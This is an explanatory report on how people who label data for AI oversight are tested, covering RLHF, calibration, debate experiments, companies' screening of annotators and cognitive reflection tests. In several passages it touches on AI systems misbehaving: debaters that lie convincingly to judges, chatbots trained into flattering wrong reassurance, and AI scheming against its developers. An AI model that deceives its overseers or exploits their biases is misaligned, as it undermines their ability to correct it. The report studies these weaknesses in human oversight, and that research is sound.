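# Testing the skills and cognitive biases of the people who label data for AI oversight

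## What are human labels used for in AI oversight, and why does the annotator's ability matter?

AI developers depend on people, called annotators, to judge what their systems produce. An annotator might pick the better of two chatbot answers, mark a factual claim as true or false, or check a software agent's log for steps that nobody authorised. An oversight label is a human judgement of an AI output that someone uses to train, evaluate or audit an AI system.

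Annotators differ in what they know, how closely they read and how easily they are fooled by a fluent wrong answer. These differences are worth measuring because mistakes in labels carry over to the systems trained on them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe human judgement as what today's oversight ultimately depends on, and warn that errors people make under time pressure become part of the AI system through training.

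### From one comparison to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it drafts two replies. Reply A correctly warns of a dangerous interaction. Reply B is longer and friendlier, but says there is no problem. An annotator reads both and chooses one. This choice is a preference comparison, a label that marks one of two or more AI outputs as the best.

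The developer collects a great many such comparisons and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which outputs people will prefer. In the usual design the reward model gives every reply a number, r, and puts the chance that people prefer A to B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50% when the two replies have equal scores and about 73% when A leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the annotators' clicks as closely as possible. The chatbot then repeatedly writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Annotators need not read any of these replies. If enough of them originally clicked on B, the chatbot comes to give long, friendly reassurance more often, on questions about medicines and possibly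 on others too.

Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimisation is a shorter method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system makes the comparisons. This is appealing, according to *Road of Large Language Model*, because high-quality human feedback requires qualified annotators, time and money. People still have to decide what the AI grader should look for, so the method still relies on human judgement, but earlier in the process and less often.

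All of these methods train on a stand-in for what people want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that reward models, preference data and written principles may each fail to capture the human objective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if reliance on AI has already weakened the raters' judgment, training on their approval will reward the conditions that make their oversight ineffective. It proposes auditing approval against an independent measure of oversight quality. A test of the annotators could be one such measure.

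Labels are also used outside training. In evaluation, people grade a system's outputs, or write the answer key that a program uses to grade them. In red-teaming, people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and somebody has to decide whether an attempt succeeded. In an audit, a person checks what a system has done, often from a sample. A single wrong label can matter more in an audit than in training, where it is one of thousands, because it may let through the only sabotaged program in the batch.

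People find this work hard. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes checking the facts in AI outputs as already a challenge for humans. Shi and colleagues put 3,957 oversight questions to 416 online raters, who judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was lying. Without AI help, committees of three raters answered 62.5% of the questions correctly. This figure does not describe everyday labelling, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, keeping only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%.

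### Why two annotators disagree

One annotator chooses the reply that warns about the medicines and another chooses the friendly one. This disagreement can have four quite different causes.

The second annotator may lack the skill in pharmacology needed to see that reply B is wrong. The same problem arises with computer code. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

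A cognitive bias is an error in judgement in a predictable direction. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) single out two that matter for oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what a person already believes. The researchers had freelancers check answers from a 2023 model by searching online, and the freelancers became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

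Random error has no consistent direction. A tired annotator may click the right-hand reply when they meant to choose the left-hand one, or the reverse. Averaging over independent annotators reduces this error because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

Two annotators may also disagree because they hold different values. When comparing two replies about assisted dying, one may think a chatbot should lay out the legal options while the other thinks it should decline, even if they agree on every fact. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that RLHF does not settle such disputes, and that people who reasonably disagree with the result lack good reason to accept it.

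Low skill, bias and random error all lead annotators away from the correct answer, so a tester can measure them by comparing labels with that answer. Values have no correct answer to compare with, and the nearest substitute is someone else's preference. For example, in one of their eight datasets, Shi and colleagues counted raters as right when they picked the reply that the original participant in a conversation had preferred. A low score on that task may mean that the rater had poor judgement, had different taste, or had not seen the earlier conversation.

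All four causes produce the same click on reply B, but they affect a reward model differently. If 90% of competent, attentive annotators would choose the correct reply, A, then by the formula above a reward model that fits their choices exactly gives A a lead of about 2.2 points. If one click in five flips at random, A's share drops to 74% and its lead to about 1.0, but A still ranks higher, and more labels make that ranking more certain. If instead a bias toward long, friendly text leads 60% of annotators to choose B, A's lead becomes −0.4, and buying another million labels from the same people only makes the estimate of that wrong number more precise. Where a 60–40 split reflects different values, the reward model treats the majority's view as the better answer for everyone.

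### Reliability, validity and calibration

A test of annotators needs to be reliable, meaning that it ranks people in much the same order when they retake it or when the tester compares their scores on its two halves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) shows why one round of scores is not enough. Its judges followed arguments between two people who defended opposite answers to a question about a story, and they picked the right answer 84% of the time. The best two judges got all 36 of their debates right between them. If every judge had the same 84% chance on every debate, two judges named in advance would manage that about once in 500 attempts. That suggests real skill, but these two were singled out afterwards for their high scores, which luck could have raised. Only a second set of debates could show how much of their lead would last.

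Validity is how well a test score measures or predicts what the tester wants it to. A reliable test can still have low validity. For example, a vocabulary test might rank people the same way every time but be useless for finding those who notice a bug in a program.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. An annotator who claims 80% confidence in each of a hundred answers should get about eighty of them right. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who claimed at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, so they were somewhat overconfident. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not, and lower scores are better. An annotator who is 95% sure scores 0.0025 when right and 0.9025 when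 wrong, so one confident mistake adds as much to the total as 361 equally confident correct answers. Good calibration does not imply ability, though. Someone who guesses at every two-way question and always reports 50% confidence is well calibrated, but their answers don't help identify which option is correct.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the Brier score to measure the accuracy and calibration of 21 human judges. The judges' scores varied more when a single adviser argued for one answer than when two debaters argued for opposite answers, mainly because some judges handled an adviser who argued for the wrong answer much better than others did. How much an annotator's ability matters therefore depends partly on the task.

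In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges' accuracy did not rise with their confidence or with the expertise they reported. Asking people how good they are is cheaper than testing them, but it may not identify the better annotators.

### The threshold conjecture and the search for superjudges

The annotator's ability matters even more when the AI knows more than the annotator. Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, considered this case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They were interested in training AI through debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honest argument is the best way to win. If so, people could supervise answers they would never have found alone, because checking the steps of an argument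 is often easier than inventing it.

Whether debate rewards honesty depends on the judge. Some judges drop a bias when a debater points it out, which gives debaters an incentive to do so. Others accept a misleading source because it suits them and dismiss any explanation of what is wrong with it, so debaters have an incentive to mislead them. Irving and Askell therefore conjectured that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and would magnify the weaknesses of judges below it.

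They called this only an intuition and did not put much weight on it. The zone between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know which side of the threshold most people are on. They worried that experiments would give overly optimistic results, because human debaters who are reluctant or unpractised liars would let the honest side win, while a trained AI system might have no trouble lying.

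Drawing on research into forecasting, Irving and Askell suggested finding "superjudges", training them or assembling them into groups. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and continued to do so for years. These "superforecasters" improved with practice and improved further when they worked in teams. Even brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters one or two years later.

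This depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. First, there must be a filter that picks out good judges, ideally without an answer key and without skewing the selection in some other way. Second, judging ability must carry over between subjects, or a judge's record on known questions won't help predict how well they judge new ones. Irving and Askell thought the second condition could be met because judging an argument is not the same as knowing the subject. To test either condition, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not.

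Later experiments give clearer evidence that the judge's ability matters than that there is a single threshold. Most of the relevant ones use weaker AI models as judges, which makes ability easy to vary but leaves open how far the results apply to people. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average when the two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This loosely fits the conjecture, since debate suited the stronger judges better. The results in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) point the other way, since debate protected judges from a confidently wrong adviser and the weaker of two 2024 models benefited most.

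In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI judges both began at about 85% accuracy. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4 to 79%. The drop could be chance (p = 0.068), but if it is real, a single threshold for accuracy before the debate cannot identify which judges a debate will help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests other factors that might. On code and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge treated the critic's words as claims to check. Where debate made no difference, judges had largely stopped checking once a critic joined in. If so, a good judge needs the habit of checking claims as well as ability, and a test of knowledge alone would not measure that habit.

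### How the UK AI Security Institute now states the problem

Irving is also a co-author of the Institute's fullest statement of the problem, though he has since become chief scientist of a new research organisation, Resolution, as Reed (2026) reports. In that paper, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement is critical at every stage of alignment training: people curate data, express preferences, audit systems and oversee them at work. Yet researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social side of those judgements. The paper lists five bottlenecks in human supervision:

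- judgement that is biased and shifts with context
- values that are plural and contested
- limited attention and throughput, while AI systems produce ever more behaviour to monitor
- limited counterfactual reasoning, meaning reasoning about what would have happened had things gone differently
- verification that stops where the supervisor's expertise stops

Most of these match a cause of disagreement between annotators. Counterfactual reasoning is the exception. It is a skill, but a tester will often have no answer key for it because the alternative events never happened.

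*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, gives examples of how context affects judgement. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, a number people have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, and people stop searching once they have found something good enough. Researchers have rarely applied findings like these to judgements of open-ended text, which most chatbot annotators work with.

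UK AISI's research agenda has a section on systematic human error, which covers the narrower problem of getting good outputs from an AI trained on the judgements of raters with less expertise than it has. UK AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that somebody could in theory know, which sets aside disputes over values. Its ideas include giving more weight to confident ratings, giving less weight to badly calibrated raters, letting raters confer before they rate, and testing whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth getting fewer labels. Giving more weight to confident ratings works only where confidence tracks accuracy, which it did not among the 2026 debate judges.

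Breaking a hard question into easier ones does not remove the difficulty either. One of the smaller questions in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree on the answer, and a wrong one could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment.

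Another approach is to design oversight that works even when judges are sometimes wrong. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the Institute, treats the human judge as a function that returns an answer with some randomness. Repeating a question enough times deals with the randomness. For systematic error, the post assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, though nobody knows which. The debater who attacks a claim may then overwrite the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions, so the claim wins only if its argument still holds after those changes.

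The value of ε depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet but on most of the strange ones a trained debater steers them to. Tests of annotators have the same problem, because a high score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well an annotator will answer questions that an AI system has, in effect, selected.

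## How do AI developers test the people they hire to label?

The most detailed public accounts come from OpenAI in 2022 and Meta in 2023. Both companies gave applicants samples of the work and compared their answers with those of company staff. Neither reported using a standard psychological test of reasoning.

### OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from the labels of about 40 contractors. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they chose these people. They wanted annotators who would notice harmful text and respect the preferences of different groups, so much of the screening concerned sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings.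 It had four parts:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive prompts and replies. The researchers had labelled the same items and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several AI replies to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote replies to a few delicate prompts. The researchers rated each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
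4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used these answers to build a team that covered many areas between them.

The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing. Because the fourth part is subjective, the researchers made the final choice by judgement, using anonymised data.

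No part of the test measured factual knowledge directly. A candidate who could not recognize a dangerous drug interaction would have lost marks only if the ranking items happened to include one and the researchers had noticed it.

OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers without testing them, to see whether people who had not trained InstructGPT would also like its answers. They did, at about the same rate. The screened annotators showed no sign of being more consistent than the untested ones. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the untested group. This doesn't mean that the screening did harm, since OpenAI was looking for alertness to harmful text rather than consistency, and people can agree by relying on the same shallow cue, such as length.

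### Meta's four tests for Llama 2

For its Llama 2 models, Meta put candidates through a longer process, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, set out test by test:

- The first test took about 50 minutes and had three timed parts, covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue, and then an average score of 4 on the other two.
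- The second had 42 questions, on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and included two answers to write. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
- The third had 31 questions, in which candidates graded answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. Meta first collected answers from members of its own team, then passed the candidates who agreed with the team on more than 26.
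- In the fourth, candidates chose at least 6 of 18 prompts and wrote replies. Staff assessed each reply, and the average had to be above 4.

Only the grammar and reading questions have answers that do not depend mainly on what Meta prefers.

It is also unclear who took the tests. Touvron and colleagues say Meta used them to select people for its data collection tasks. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documents, links the tests to the people who wrote example answers and finds no confirmation that the people who made preference comparisons also took them. Meta collected about 1.4 million of those comparisons, so people who never took the tests may have done much of the labelling that shaped the model.

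### What 31 questions can tell apart

The third test has a pass mark exact enough to calculate how well it separates candidates. Suppose a candidate would agree with Meta's team on a proportion p of all questions of this kind, and that the answers are independent of one another. To pass, the candidate must agree on at least 27 of the 31. The chance of agreeing on exactly k questions is

C(31, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(31 − k),

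where C(31, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 31. Adding this up for k = 27, 28, 29, 30 and 31 gives the chance of passing.

| True rate of agreement with the team | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 98% |

The test removes almost everyone who guesses. Even if every question had only two options, someone flipping a coin would pass about once in 59,000 attempts.

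The test is less good at telling fairly good candidates from good ones. A candidate who agrees with the team 80% of the time disagrees twice as often as one who agrees 90% of the time, yet passes nearly a quarter of the time, and about one in five of the candidates at 90% fail. If equal numbers of people at 70%, 80% and 90% applied, about 24% of those who passed would come from the two weaker groups. Retakes would make this worse, because a candidate at 80% given three attempts at fresh versions of the test would pass at least once 54% of the time.

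More questions would separate the candidates better. With 124 questions and the same percentage pass mark, about 3% of candidates with 80% accuracy would pass, and about 89% of those with 90% accuracy. But if several questions test the same guideline, the answers are not independent, and the test separates people less well than these figures indicate.

The pass mark also suggests that Meta chose questions with fairly clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that in earlier OpenAI work on comparing summaries, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A candidate who agreed with Meta's team at that rate would pass about 5% of the time. If Meta's questions were as hard to agree on as those summaries, most of its own staff might fail the test. Clear questions are fairer to candidates, but they can't show how candidates handle contested ones.

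### Twelve workers out of 200

Agreement between annotators is easy to measure, but an academic study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, shows that it may be a poor sign of quality. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) looked for workers who could judge machine-written summaries. They admitted only people in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%, and 200 took part.

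Workers first completed a qualification task, in which they studied the instructions, restated them in their own words and judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the article. The researchers compared these judgements with their own. They also checked workers' attention by hiding, in the last document, an instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Of the 200 workers, 62 failed this check despite their near-perfect approval records. Only 26 both passed it and made at most one mistake elsewhere.

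These 26 workers could go on to an endurance task, in which they spent about an hour scoring how well summaries captured the important points of articles. Workers passed if they finished, whatever scores they gave, and 12 of them finished. One of the 12 submitted most of the tasks in less time than it takes to read the articles, so the two stages still let through someone who was apparently not doing the work. The whole search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers.

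The researchers then gave the 12 workers a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight finished it within a week. They agreed with each other far more than 276 workers who had not taken the tests. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.534 for the screened workers and 0.080 for the others.

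Zhang and colleagues also compared the workers' scores with experts' scores on a sample of 50 questions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both groups put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, too wide to show whether the workers agreed with the experts at all. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reached 0.83 on the same questions, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96, so it probably matched the experts more closely than the workers did.

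The experts' agreement with one another was 0.52, almost the same as the workers'. Both groups were moderately consistent, but they seem to have judged somewhat different things. To qualify, the workers had matched the researchers' ratings nearly perfectly on a few summaries, but there is no evidence that this close agreement carried over to the new job.

### Credentials and skill tests in 2025 and 2026

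For difficult professional work, some evaluators now rely on credentials. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI-made documents, spreadsheets and other work products with those of human professionals in 44 occupations. The people who wrote its tasks needed at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and management, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They averaged 14 years in their occupation.

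Patwardhan and colleagues give less detail about the graders, whose judgements count as oversight labels. The graders are described only as additional experts in the relevant occupation, so it is unclear whether they went through the same steps. They compared the products without being told who or what had made them, took over an hour on average per comparison and wrote detailed justifications.

Despite their long experience and an hour's work, the graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, close to the figure for InstructGPT's general contractors. The tasks are too different to compare the two figures directly. Some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste, because graders often considered style and layout as well as correctness.

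Experience in a job is stronger evidence that someone can do the work than that they can find flaws in somebody else's. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving annotators an easier task. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with medical records, used 11 clinicians with 5 to 12 years' experience, recruited through networks at Stanford. A board-certified specialist had already answered the clinical question behind each task. The clinicians checked that the task and its marking scheme still matched the specialist's answer, that the reasoning made sense and that no danger to patients had been introduced.

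Much of what is known about recent skill tests for annotators comes from workers who spoke to reporters. In September 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, told its annotators to take tests that would determine their future roles. According to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*, they had less than 24 hours to complete them. The subjects included science, coding, safety and Grok's personality. In one test, for "Shitposters and Doomscrollers", workers had to rank posts on the social network X from "Weak" to "Banger", pick out spam, share their favourite memes and send a screenshot of their own activity on the site. In an audio test, they had to tell an AI-generated voice from a human one.

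Scores on these tests can mean very different things. The audio test has correct answers, because whoever made the clips knows which voice is artificial. Whether a post is a "Banger" is a matter of opinion, so a high score shows that the worker shares the marker's sense of humour. xAI may have wanted that for a chatbot that jokes, but it is poor evidence of the worker's judgement about anything else.

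xAI began laying people off on the day the tests were due. The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* reports that about 500 employees lost their jobs, including a third of the annotation team, as the company replaced generalists with specialists. The reports do not show whether test scores decided who was laid off.

xAI has continued to look for subject knowledge. In March 2026 it was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts as annotators, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). That month one anonymous applicant on the job-review site Glassdoor described a 100-question assignment, a technical interview, a background check and two weeks of training. The applicant advised others to study questions from the FE exam, a licensing exam for engineers in the United States. If this unverified account is accurate, at least some xAI applicants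 now face a test of knowledge with answers that the company did not invent.

### How little developers now disclose

Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six families of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to September 2025, to find out how each company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. Nearly all the useful information dates from 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI published nothing further on the subject with GPT-4 or its successors, and Meta published nothing on it with Llama 3 or 4. Chalkidis found no information for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The documents for Google's Gemini mention diversity among the people who create some of the data, but not how the company screens them. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that outside platforms engage and manage the workers who choose between outputs, so these platforms may do some of the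 screening.

Chalkidis suggests reasons for the silence besides commercial secrecy: companies now write more about reasoning and other new abilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and AI-generated data has replaced much of the human data. These documents don't show whether the people who now compare replies for a leading chatbot have taken any test, or what they had to do to pass it. GDPval is a partial exception, but its experts worked on an evaluation, and OpenAI gave more detail about the people who wrote the questions than about those who marked the answers.

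### Skill or conformity?

Annotation teams often test labelers with gold questions, which are items with a trusted answer. In the screening for InstructGPT and Llama 2, the trusted answer was usually the one the company's staff had chosen. A candidate could match it by judging well or by sharing the staff's tastes, assumptions and blind spots.

Suppose a candidate who is always right takes a test like Meta's third, and the staff's answers are right 90% of the time. The candidate would agree with the staff on 90% of such questions and so have a 19% chance of failing. If the questions were harder and the staff were right only 80% of the time, the same candidate would fail 77% of the time. Someone who shared all the staff's mistakes would always pass. The test therefore works worst on the subjects the staff know least about, which are also where a developer most needs outside help.

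Screening of this kind can also select annotators who share the staff's biases. If the staff prefer long, friendly replies, they will tend to hire annotators who prefer them too. The annotators will then agree with each other, which looks like a sign of good labelling. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem when they described InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" rather than to human values in general.

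Screening may also select for political conformity. In Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, an anonymous xAI worker said annotators' training appeared designed to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs. This is one person's impression, and xAI did not comment. But a pass mark based on agreement could have that effect even if nobody intended it, because people who would label everything else well can fail on a few politically charged questions.

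Some tasks do need a shared standard, and the developer has to set it. When an annotator decides whether a reply breaks a content policy, the right answer is whatever the policy implies, and even a thoughtful annotator who applies a personal policy instead is making mistakes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same choice between two replies could therefore be correct in one job and wrong in the other. Annotators could not work out which rule applied from general ability alone, and if they each used their own rules, a reward model trained on their labels would learn a mixture that nobody had chosen.

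Anthropic took a looser approach in 2022. As Chalkidis recounts, it favoured its most prolific Mechanical Turk workers, did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It hoped for diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd. This avoids selecting for the staff's opinions, but it doesn't protect against errors when most workers share a bias or can't answer a question.

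The case for a shared standard is stronger for questions of policy than for questions of fact. Company guidelines can determine whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying, but not whether two medicines interact or a program runs. A developer could mark the two kinds of question separately, checking policy answers against those of its staff and factual answers against evidence from outside the company. OpenAI asked candidates to rank only by overall quality, so one who scored below 75% might have misread the company's priorities, missed a factual error or noticed one that the researchers had missed.

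## Which tests measure reading, reasoning and knowledge?

Psychologists have written many short tests whose answers do not depend on an employer's preferences, and researchers have given some of them to people who work with AI. After 192 people had questioned a chatbot about law, medicine and an invented language, Recchia and colleagues tested their numeracy, logic, resistance to tempting wrong answers and skill at a grid puzzle. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) gave tests with tempting wrong answers to 49 Mechanical Turk annotators who wrote reading-comprehension questions. Most of these tests take a few minutes, and most measure more than the ability they are named after.

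### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a short test whose questions suggest a quick wrong answer that reflection can correct. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced it with three questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out how much the ball costs.

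The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. But a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10,

which gives 2b = 0.10 and a price of 5 cents.

In the second item, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, although 100 minutes is tempting. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say how long it takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, although many people say 24.

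The score is the number of correct answers. Frederick collected scores from 3,428 people, most of them students, who averaged 1.24 out of 3. A third got no answers right, and only 17% got all three. Averages ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo, where 64% scored zero, to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In many groups, the test therefore cannot rank the people in the weaker half, who all have the same score.

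There is good evidence that the wrong answers are tempting. Some people crossed out "10 cents" and wrote "5 cents" next to it, but nobody did the reverse. People also did much better on a similar problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. With such awkward numbers there is no obvious answer, so people work it out. People who answered "10 cents" to the original problem guessed that 92% of people would solve it, while those who solved it guessed 62%. Those who got it wrong apparently didn't find it difficult, which is worrying in an annotator because people seldom check an answer that seems obvious.

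### Longer and more verbal versions

Three items are too few for a reliable score, and all three involve arithmetic. Later researchers have tried to fix one or both problems. In 2014 Toplak, West and Stanovich added four more numerical items, for a total of seven. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, collected brain teasers for a four-item test, the CRT-2, that needs little mathematics. *Measuring cognitive reflection without maths* (Sirota, Dewberry and colleagues, 2021) introduced a ten-item verbal test.

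The table gives shortened examples. The seven-item examples use the names and numbers from Malaviya and colleagues' version, which differ from the originals so that annotators could not simply remember the answers.

| Version | Item | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-item | Jason empties a barrel of water in 6 days and Jen in 12. How long do they take together? | 9 days | 4 days |
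| Seven-item | Aidan's mark is both 25th from the top and 25th from the bottom. How big is the class? | 50 | 49 |
| Seven-item | Shares worth $5,000 fall by 50%, then rise by 75%. Is the owner ahead or behind? | Ahead | Behind |
| CRT-2 | A farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die. How many remain? | 7 | 8 |
| CRT-2 | How much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long? | 27 cubic feet | None |
| Verbal | Everything in a one-storey house is pink. What colour are the stairs? | Pink | There are no stairs |
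| Verbal | An electric train runs east and the wind blows west. Where does the smoke go? | West | There is no smoke |

Sirota and colleagues started with 46 candidate items and kept those that between 20% and 70% of people solved, that drew the tempting answer often enough and that few people had seen before. They asked four experienced psychologists which items were suitable, but the four agreed no better than chance, so the researchers based the final choice on test-takers' responses.

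Seven of the ten verbal items contain a false assumption, such as smoke from an electric train. Noticing one is similar to what an annotator does when a user's question or a chatbot's reply assumes something untrue, but it also requires knowing the relevant fact. One item asks how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, and the correct answer is none, because the ark was Noah's. Malaviya and colleagues left that item out because it needs cultural knowledge. Other items depend on knowing that egg yolks are yellow, or that a man with a widow is dead. An annotator who reads English as a second language could miss the widow item just because they don't know the word.

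A correct answer does not prove that someone reflected. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, 201 people took the verbal test while saying their thoughts aloud. Most correct answers involved reflection and most tempting wrong answers did not, but some people saw the right answer immediately and others thought hard and still got it wrong.

### How much of the score is arithmetic?

People who are good with numbers do better on the original CRT. Thomson and Oppenheimer gave 143 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the CRT, the CRT-2 and an 11-item numeracy test. Numeracy scores correlated at 0.58 with the CRT and 0.31 with the CRT-2.

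Part of that difference could be noise. An unreliable test correlates weakly with everything, because luck makes up more of its score. The usual measure of reliability for a single sitting is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who get one item right tend to get the others right too. It was 0.62 for the CRT, 0.51 for the CRT-2 and 0.72 for the numeracy test, and testers usually hope for at least 0.7. To estimate what the correlation would be without noise, researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

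CRT: 0.576 / √(0.624 × 0.719) = 0.86

CRT-2: 0.307 / √(0.511 × 0.719) = 0.51

The CRT-2 therefore overlaps less with numeracy, even after allowing for its lower reliability. In Sirota and colleagues' study of 270 people, numeracy correlated 0.36 with the verbal test, which had a reliability of 0.80, and 0.51 with the seven-item numerical test. The same correction for reliability raises these correlations to 0.52 and 0.78. Removing numbers seems to have reduced the overlap no further than the CRT-2 did, although the two groups of people were different. The remaining overlap probably reflects general ability, or willingness to take care over a test, rather than arithmetic. The verbal test also correlated 0.34 with vocabulary and 0.30 with a test of reasoning about shapes.

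Testers can learn more from the numerical items by scoring each answer as correct, a tempting error or another error. Thomson and Oppenheimer credit this method to Sinayev and Peters. Suppose one annotator answers the three original items with 5 cents, 20 minutes and 47 days. This person avoided all three tempting answers but miscalculated once, so the score is 3 out of 3 for reflection and 2 out of 3 for calculation. Another answers 5 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days. This person avoided only one tempting answer and calculated that item correctly, so the score is 1 out of 3 for reflection and 1 out of 1 for calculation. Ordinary scoring gives them 2 and 1, which doesn't show that the first needs help with calculation and the second with reflection. Only 3% of answers to the CRT-2 were "other" errors, compared with 11% for the original, so the ordinary CRT-2 score is close to a count of tempting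 answers avoided.

Researchers disagree about whether reflection adds to the CRT's predictive power. Sinayev and Peters separated reflection from calculation and found that calculation accounted for the test's power to predict good decisions, while avoiding the tempting answer added nothing. Sirota and colleagues, however, cite evidence that CRT scores predict things, such as religious belief, that numeracy cannot fully explain. The dispute matters less for choosing annotators than for psychology, since a developer may want both abilities. But it matters a great deal if the developer plans to train people to slow down, because slowing down won't help someone who can't do the calculation.

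### Numeracy tests

Numeracy tests measure calculation directly, and their questions usually have no tempting wrong answer. Three questions that Schwartz and colleagues published in 1997 are among the most widely used. Test-takers estimate how many heads will come up in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin (500) and how many of 1,000 lottery players will win if each has a 1% chance (10), then give the percentage of tickets that win if the chance is 1 in 1,000 (0.1%).

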